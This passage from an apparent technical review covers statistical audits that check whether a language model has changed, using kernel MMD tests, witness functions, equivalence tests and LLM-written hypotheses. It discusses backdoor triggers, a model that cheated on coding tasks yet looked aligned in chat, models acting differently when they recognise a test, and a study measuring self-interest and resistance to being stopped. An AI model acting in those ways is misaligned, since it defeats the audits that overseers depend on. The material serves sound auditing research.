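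A neural-network classifier can also supply the witness. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) uses the network's logit, the log-odds it assigns to one sample over the other. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, prove that training a function to output 1 for one sample and 0 for the other, with the usual squared-error loss, also maximises the ratio of signal to noise. For samples of equal size, the ideal function is

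h(z) = P(z)/(P(z) + Q(z))

which is the probability that output z came from the reference model. Any standard machine-learning library can therefore learn a good witness.

In tests of 33 kinds of change to each of two image collections, automated training detected 87% of the changes with 10,000 images per sample, compared with 79% for MMDAgg and 65% for a deep kernel. With 10 images per sample, MMDAgg detected slightly more than automated training, 20% against 17%. Replacing the predicted probabilities with yes-or-no guesses reduced the power from 61% to 51% with 500 images. The auditor can also use the probabilities to rank outputs, which isn't possible with yes-or-no guesses.

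### Uses on language models

Recent work on language models has also used witness functions for other purposes. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to tell human writing from a language model's. Earlier detectors add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a passage. AdaDetectGPT first transforms each log-probability with a learned function, called a witness. When the detector had access to the model that wrote the text, this improved the AUC by 12.5% to 37% over the best alternative. The method learns which log-probabilities distinguish people from models, so its witness isn't a difference of mean embeddings, and the experiments didn't compare versions of a model.

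Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, use the MMD witness to train a model. They asked a small Qwen model to toss a biased coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 68%. The fix compares the model with the target distribution. With an exact-match kernel, the witness for an outcome is the model's probability of producing it minus the target probability. Training samples a group of 64 answers and gives each one the reward

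2 × (target probability − share of the other 63 answers with the same outcome)

An answer gets a positive reward if its outcome is too rare in the group and a negative one if it is too common. The formula leaves out the answer itself because counting it would add a term that pushes the model towards fewer outcomes.

After training, the probability of heads fell to 4%. On five families of distributions that the model hadn't trained on, the median error fell from 0.59 to 0.38, while scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, barely changed. A simpler reward that used only the sign of the witness worked about as well for most distributions but failed on those with many rare outcomes, where the median error was 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full witness. These tasks have short lists of possible answers, and Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text for later work.

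### Putting the difference into words

A language model can also read the outputs. The pipeline in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* doesn't use a kernel, but it follows the last steps of the procedure above. It groups prompts by topic and splits each group into two parts, keeping all the answers to a prompt in the same part. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first part and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model receives the hypothesis and single answers from the other part, without labels showing which model wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the description of either model. A rank test then checks whether the scores separate the models.

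With up to 135 hypotheses per comparison, some would pass by chance. The pipeline therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hypotheses among those it accepts, to 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × (its rank)/(number of hypotheses), and accepts the hypotheses up to and including that rank. With 15 hypotheses, the threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.033, whereas a Bonferroni correction would use 0.0033 for every hypothesis.

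To check the pipeline, the researchers gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, and repeated this for 36 personas. The pipeline generated hypotheses from 35 groups of prompts about other subjects, and almost all of the hypotheses passed. Only about 65% of the groups produced a hypothesis that named the hidden persona. The rest mostly produced hypotheses about related but vaguer traits, so a hypothesis can help to tell two models apart without identifying what changed.

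The pipeline also compared three real models with altered versions. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that passed, for three sets of prompts:

| Change | Personality statements (135) | Factual completions (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

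The model with ten edited facts often drifted to the subject of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the edits involved Tirana, the Albanian capital, which probably explains some of this. The model that had "forgotten" Harry Potter left more blanks and made more errors when completing factual text about other subjects. An auditor who used only the personality statements would have found nothing wrong with this model.

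The method costs about $0.09 per hypothesis, which is cheap enough to combine with a kernel test. One could use the witness function to select the clearest examples for the first language model, instead of giving it random answers. Those examples would exaggerate the difference, but the check on held-out answers would show how well the description fits ordinary ones.

### What the scores leave out

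A witness function reveals only differences that the kernel's features capture. For the two server-tidying agents described earlier, the mean embeddings under the Hamming kernel are identical, so the witness function is zero for every reply. Kübler and colleagues saw a similar effect with learned witnesses. When they replaced raw pixels with the outputs of a pretrained image classifier, the test detected slight pixel noise in only 3% of runs with 10,000 images per sample, compared with 80% for raw pixels. The pretrained features did better when one digit or type of object was missing, detecting the change in 47% of runs with 20 images, compared with 33% for raw pixels.

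An output with an extreme score is much more typical of one model than the other, but it may be harmless. Suppose an update raises the share of answers with tables from 1% to 14%, and the share that recommend a dangerous dose from 0% to 0.2%. With a kernel that compares only these categories, an answer with a table scores −0.13 and an answer with a dangerous dose scores −0.002. A reviewer who starts with the lowest scores would therefore see the tables before the dangerous doses.

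An ideal learned witness would instead rank the dangerous dose above the tables. Only the updated model recommends the dangerous dose, so P/(P + Q) is 0 for that answer and about 0.07 for an answer with a table. But a classifier can only learn this from examples, and about 61% of samples of 250 answers would contain no dangerous dose. An auditor concerned about harm would do better to search for harmful answers directly and compare how often each model gives them.

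Little published work seems to use a witness function to compare two versions of a language model. The work on generated digits compared networks with real data, and AgentProv's breakdown ranks prompts without scoring individual outputs. The persona experiment suggests a test. Researchers could give one copy of a model a hidden instruction, sort both copies' answers by witness score and ask readers to guess the instruction from the answers at each end. If readers shown randomly chosen answers guessed just as well, the witness function would not have helped.

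## What do these tests miss, and what does a detected difference not show?

Suppose an update's only effect is that 1% of a model's answers now contain dangerous advice. A kernel test on a few hundred answers from each version will almost certainly miss the change, although anyone who read those answers would probably find an example.

### Rare changes

Let P be the reference model's distribution and R the distribution of the new answers. If the tested model gives a new answer with probability ε and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its distribution is Q = (1 − ε)P + εR. Its mean embedding is the same mixture, (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_R, so the difference between the two models' mean embeddings is only ε times the difference between μ_P and μ_R. Squaring gives

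MMD²(P, Q) = ε² MMD²(P, R)

When 1% of answers change (ε = 0.01), MMD² is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if every answer had changed. The noise in the estimate falls in proportion to 1/n, so the number of answers needed, n, grows as 1/ε². Making the new answers more extreme, such as lethal instead of rude, barely helps detection, because MMD²(P, R) can't exceed 2 when the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1.

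No other test avoids this in general. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (Hagrass and Sriperumbudur, 2026) cites a proof that the smallest MMD a test can reliably detect for every possible pair of distributions shrinks, at best, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of outputs. This is a worst-case result, however, and some rare changes are much easier to find with another method.

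Suppose the reference model's answers fall evenly into 20 harmless categories, and the tested model sometimes gives an answer from a new, harmful category. The table shows how many answers give a 95% chance of success with a kernel test at α = 0.05 and with a simple search for a harmful answer. The test's kernel is 1 when two answers share a category and 0 otherwise.

| Share of harmful answers | Kernel test, answers per model | Seeing one harmful answer |
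|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20,000 | about 300 |
| 0.2% | about 480,000 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | about 1.9 million | about 3,000 |

The last column comes from 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful. For 300 answers and ε = 1%, it is 95%.

One harmful answer shows that the tested model differs from the reference model only if the auditor already knows that the reference model never gives one. If the auditor has to learn this from a sample, a permutation test needs at least six harmful answers from the tested model and none from the reference model to reach p ≤ 0.05. Getting six with 95% probability takes about 1,050 answers from each model. Counting harmful answers also requires large samples if the reference model occasionally misbehaves. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each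 model.

A person or a classifier also has to recognise the harmful answers. Kaplan's automatic classifier flagged 77% of known-harmful medical answers and none of the matching correct ones. With a similar classifier, the number of answers needed rises from 300 to about 390. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would be much worse, because a single flag would no longer show that the model had given a harmful answer.

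The kernel test does so badly in this example because the frequencies of the 20 harmless categories vary by chance from sample to sample, and the harmful answers have to stand out against the total of that variation. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur describe the general problem, which is that MMD² gives less weight to components in which the outputs vary little, so the test can miss a difference confined to those components. Their remedy divides each component's squared difference by roughly its variance plus a small constant. A chi-squared test on the 21 categories applies a similar correction and would need about 2,500 answers per model at ε = 1%, instead of 20,000. But reweighting can help only if the kernel's features separate the harmful answers from the others.

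The test's chance of detecting rare answers also depends on how they are spread over the prompts. Suppose an audit has 25 equally likely prompts and uses a same-prompt kernel. If 1% of the answers to every prompt are harmful, MMD² is one twenty-fifth of what it would be if all the harmful answers came from one prompt and made up 25% of the answers to that prompt. Rare failures tend to cluster by prompt, so the kernel test has a somewhat better chance than the table suggests if the audit includes a prompt that produces them.

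A non-significant kernel test provides almost no reassurance about rare harmful outputs. With 250 answers and a 1% rate of harmful ones, the test in the example would give a significant result little more often than its 5% false positive rate, even though 92% of such samples would contain at least one harmful answer. It would be better to check the same answers for harm. If none of the 250 is harmful, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate on those prompts is below about 1.2%.

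### Prompts that nobody sent

The null hypothesis covers only the prompt distribution, so collecting more answers to the same prompts doesn't show whether the models differ on other prompts. In the audit of the model that had "forgotten" Harry Potter, for example, side effects appeared in factual completions but not in answers to personality statements. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* lists this dependence on prompts among its limitations and warns that a method based on typical outputs may miss rare or adversarial failures.

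The extreme case is a backdoor, where someone trains a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, an auditor who draws 1,000 prompts at random has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the sample does include it, a same-prompt kernel multiplies each prompt's MMD² by the square of that prompt's probability, so a total change of behaviour on that one prompt would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

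The trigger can also be a whole type of task. Kaplan describes earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat evaluations but remained misaligned when acting as an agent. Comparing its chat answers with those of a well-behaved model could have revealed very little difference.

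A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If both versions do this, an audit can miss differences in their ordinary use because it compares only their test behaviour. Kaplan's questions had this weakness, as two AI judges rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. However, the questions that looked most like tests showed about as much change as the others, and the condition in which the model mentioned being tested most often (on 75% of questions) produced no change. This is mild evidence that recognition didn't distort the results, but as Kaplan acknowledges, it doesn't apply to a model that hides a change on purpose.

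Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognise well-known benchmark prompts, answer them with the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. An auditor who used those prompts would test only the genuine model and miss the substitution.

The best defence is to draw prompts unpredictably from the traffic the auditor cares about. A customer can do this with their own logs, so the result at least covers the way they use the model. To check for a suspected trigger, the auditor has to put candidate triggers into the prompts and compare the two models' answers. This requires some idea of what the trigger might be, which the test can't supply.

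### Reporting a result that isn't significant

Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that the models are the same, and anyone who wants a non-significant result can get one by collecting fewer answers. A report that a test "found no difference" should therefore include the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected.

The smallest detectable change is easy to calculate for a single rate. Kaplan reports the smallest change that a comparison would detect 80% of the time at α = 0.05, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). If the reference model refuses 20% of the time, a comparison using 250 independent answers from each model would detect a rise to about 31%. Halving the detectable change takes about four times as many answers, or four times as many questions if the answers cluster by question.

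For MMD the calculation is harder, because the noise depends on how the models differ. A condition in an appendix by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues leads to a cautious figure. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and a threshold of c/n for MMD², the test has roughly the intended power if

MMD ≥ [√2 · z + √(2z² + c)]/√n

where z is 0.84 for 80% power. With the 20 harmless categories and 250 answers per model, c is about 1.1 and the smallest detectable MMD² is about 0.031. This is pessimistic because the formula assumes the largest noise that any such kernel could produce. A direct calculation for a change spread over the existing categories gives about 0.008. That would be the result, for example, if ten categories rose from 5% to 7% of the answers and the other ten fell to 3%.

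The example with percentages is easier to understand than a value of 0.008, which means little to a reader. An auditor who can run the reference model can produce similar examples for real text by mixing answers from an altered copy into the reference model's answers and finding the smallest share that the test detects in 80% of runs. The auditor could then report, for instance, that the test would probably have detected an 8-bit copy that supplied half the answers, but not one that supplied a fifth.

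A confidence interval for MMD² gives more information, but the usual formula (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) fails when the models are similar. The estimate follows a normal distribution in large samples only if the true value is above zero. At zero it has the lopsided distribution described earlier, and just above zero the normal approximation is still poor. *Nonparametric inference on non-negative dissimilarity measures* (2023) therefore advises against the usual interval. It instead builds an interval by inverting a test, which means testing each possible value of the discrepancy and keeping those that aren't rejected.

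### Testing for equivalence

A customer often wants positive evidence that two models are close enough. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, provide a test for this by reversing the hypotheses. The auditor chooses a margin θ, and the null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least that much. There is also a "robust" test, which ignores differences smaller than the margin:

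| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | MMD = 0 | The models differ |
| Robust | MMD ≤ θ | The models differ by more than θ |
| Equivalence | MMD ≥ θ | The models differ by less than θ |

Collecting too few answers makes an equivalence test harder to pass. The false positive rate of an equivalence test is the probability of declaring two models equivalent when they aren't.

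Liu and Gandy's more reliable version uses the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Compute the biased estimate of MMD² and take its square root to get the MMD between the two samples.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the reference outputs, and compute its MMD from the original reference sample. Do the same for the tested outputs and add the two values.
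3. Repeat step 2 many times and find the 95th percentile of the sums. Call it η.
4. Declare the models equivalent if the MMD from step 1 plus η is less than θ.

MMD obeys the triangle inequality because it is a distance between average features. The true MMD between the models therefore can't exceed the MMD between the samples plus each sample's distance from its own model. The values in step 2 estimate how large those last two distances are likely to be. If the true MMD is θ or more, the test can pass the models only when these two distances add up to more than η, which happens about 5% of the time. This guarantee is for large samples and independent outputs, so clustered outputs would require resampling whole clusters.

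The same inequality gives a confidence interval, because the true MMD lies within η of the observed MMD with a probability of at least about 95%. In the example with 20 categories and 250 answers per model, η is about 0.145. Two identical models would typically have an observed MMD of about 0.086, so their interval would run from 0 to about 0.23.

Liu and Gandy also describe a version based on the normal approximation. It recognises equivalent models more often, but it also passes too many models whose difference is right at the edge of the margin, especially when the margin is small. When they compared images of the handwritten digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s, the normal version wrongly declared equivalence too often, while the bootstrap version controlled its error rate.

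### Why the margin is hard to choose

In some clinical trials, regulations suggest how different two drugs may be and still count as equivalent. Nobody has set such a limit for the MMD between two language models, and a limit for one kernel wouldn't carry over to another. The scale of the MMD depends on the bandwidth and, with a same-prompt kernel, on the number of prompts, because the formula for MMD² divides by that number. Even with a fixed rule for choosing the bandwidth, such as the median heuristic, the meaning of a given limit depends on the data.

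Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest margin at which the test would pass two identical models with a chosen probability, such as 80%. In the example with 20 categories, this gives a margin of about 0.28 for 250 answers per model. But a model that never used ten of the categories, and used the other ten twice as often, would have an MMD of only 0.22, so the auditor would have to call it equivalent. With 10,000 answers per model, the margin falls to 0.044, which corresponds to ten categories rising from 5% to 6% and the other ten falling to 4%.

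That method therefore bases the margin on what the sample size can support, not on what a user can tolerate, and an auditor who collects fewer samples gets a wider margin. It is better to fix the margin in advance, using changes whose importance people can judge. For example, an auditor could measure the MMD between the reference model and a 16-bit copy that the customer accepts, and set the margin a little above it. The real audit then has to use the same kernel, bandwidth and prompts.

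Passing an equivalence test doesn't rule out rare harm, whatever the margin, because of the ε² law. With a margin of 0.044, a tested model that gave harmful answers 4% of the time and otherwise matched the reference model would still count as equivalent. The margin limits the difference between the models' average features, which a small share of harmful answers barely changes.

Margins are much easier to choose for a named behaviour. Kaplan uses 5 percentage points as a reference for "no effect" and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies within it. A reader can disagree with 5 points and substitute their own figure, which is hardly possible with an MMD of 0.044. (Kaplan concedes that this reference was not fixed before the measurements.)

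### Different doesn't mean worse

Two separately trained or served models almost never have exactly the same output distribution, so a large enough sample will nearly always produce a rejection if the kernel can detect the difference. With 100,000 answers from each model, a test would detect a rise in refusals from 20% to 20.5% about 80% of the time, though few users would care about so small a change. The audits of live services showed that a short system prompt or a different software library can also produce a rejection without any change to the weights.

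A significant result therefore needs an estimate of size, but MMD² is only a rough guide to how much a difference matters. Gao and colleagues compared the Hamming MMD² between pairs of Llama endpoints and local copies with the difference in their accuracy on HumanEval's programming problems. The two were moderately related, with differences in accuracy accounting for about 39% of the variation in MMD² (R² = 0.392). This figure may overstate the relationship because each endpoint appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

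Some pairs had a high MMD² but nearly equal accuracy. Often both models in the pair solved fewer than 10% of the problems, as with the endpoint that wrote incorrect code and the 4-bit copy that wrote nonsense. Models can also have a low MMD² but very different accuracy. Suppose two models always write the same 50-token solution to an arithmetic problem except for the last token, the answer, which only one of them always gets right while the other always gets it wrong. Their Hamming MMD² is only 2% of the value for two fixed texts with no matching tokens.

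MMD² measures the size of a difference between two models but not its direction, so the comparison with HumanEval used the absolute difference in accuracy. Fixing a bug and introducing it would give the same value, and a developer who made a model safer should expect the test to reject the hypothesis that the old and new versions behave the same. To find out which model is better, the auditor has to use a measure of quality, such as accuracy.

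### A study with known doses of harm

Kaplan's October 2026 study tests for named behaviours and doesn't use a kernel test. An AI classifier labels each answer as aligned or not, and the study compares the share of aligned answers before and after a change. One set of 30 questions tests whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task needs ("self-interest"). Another 30 test whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and a third set contains 35 harmful requests.

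Before looking for changes, Kaplan ran a null test by sampling every model twice and comparing the two samples. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, as expected by chance. He then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before answering, on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The reference model was a copy trained only on correct answers, to isolate the effect of the harmful ones.

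That choice of reference matters when distinguishing change from harm. Kaplan also measured power-seeking from the model's internal activations. Training on correct advice alone shifted this measure about twice as much as adding harmful answers then did, but it didn't worsen the model's behaviour on self-interest. An auditor who compared the fine-tuned model only with the original would have found a large internal change and might have attributed it to the wrong cause.

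In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour and averaged the scores. The model trained entirely on harmful answers scored 2.6 percentage points lower overall than the one trained on correct answers, but the interval (−8.2 to +2.4) included zero. Self-interest, taken alone, had worsened by about 18 points. Choosing a behaviour because it shows a large change exaggerates the change, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments. The drop was then 12 points, with an interval of 8 to 17.

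A kernel test can miss a concentrated change in much the same way. Every unchanged feature adds noise, as the harmless categories did in the earlier example. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel as they can in an average, though, because the test adds up squared differences.

The most surprising result concerned reasoning. Kaplan gave the same fine-tuned models the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

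| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers passed as equivalent to the reference model within 3 points with reasoning on, but was 30 points worse with reasoning off. The internal reading had also moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful model, so the training had changed the model even though its answers with reasoning on didn't show it.

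A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment with the 75% model, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. The model didn't seem to be hiding misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers, since fewer than 2% of its replies combined the two. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that reasoning also lets its original safety training take effect again. Part of the effect is a ceiling, because reasoning made every version more aligned and differences shrink near the top of the scale, but a ceiling can't explain a gap of 30 points.

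A kernel test should therefore define each distribution by its reasoning setting, along with the temperature and length limit. If users can turn reasoning on and off, an auditor should test both settings as separate comparisons. How the test handles unfinished answers also matters. Fine-tuning made the model much more likely to run out of tokens while reasoning. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept the answer, the 75% model showed a small drop of about 4 points. Discarding unfinished answers may therefore remove some of the most informative ones.

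Kaplan didn't run a kernel test on the replies. Such a test might have detected a difference in wording even with reasoning on, because the classifier ignores most features of a text. But the test wouldn't have shown that the difference was related to self-interest. The study also covers only two small models, with one training run for most doses, so it is unclear whether reasoning hides as much in larger models.

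### When to use a general test

A general kernel test is most useful when the auditor doesn't know in advance what might have changed and the change is likely to affect a large share of the answers. A provider that swaps the model or applies a watermark alters the wording of almost every completion, and any list of behaviours to check might miss that. Auditors can also use the test without agreeing on which answers are good.

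A targeted measure is better if the auditor can name the harm, particularly if the harm is rare. It shows whether the harm has increased or decreased, its margin is in units that people understand, and extra features don't make it less sensitive. But it covers only the behaviours the auditor has chosen to measure. For example, Kaplan's main experiments would have missed a new tendency to flatter users, because none of the three sets of questions tests for it.

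An auditor could use the same answers for a kernel test at α = 0.04 and a comparison of harmful-answer rates at α = 0.01, which keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%. If only the kernel test rejects, the auditor knows that something has changed and can read the outputs with extreme witness scores to form a hypothesis. If only the comparison shows a significant increase in harmful answers, the non-significant kernel result is no reason to doubt that increase.

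Both methods need fewer answers when the prompts make the harm more likely. Raising its rate from 0.1% to 1% cuts the number needed to see an example from about 3,000 to 300, and the number needed for the kernel test by a factor of about 100. The rate on such prompts doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter the harm, so the auditor needs a separate sample of ordinary prompts to estimate that.
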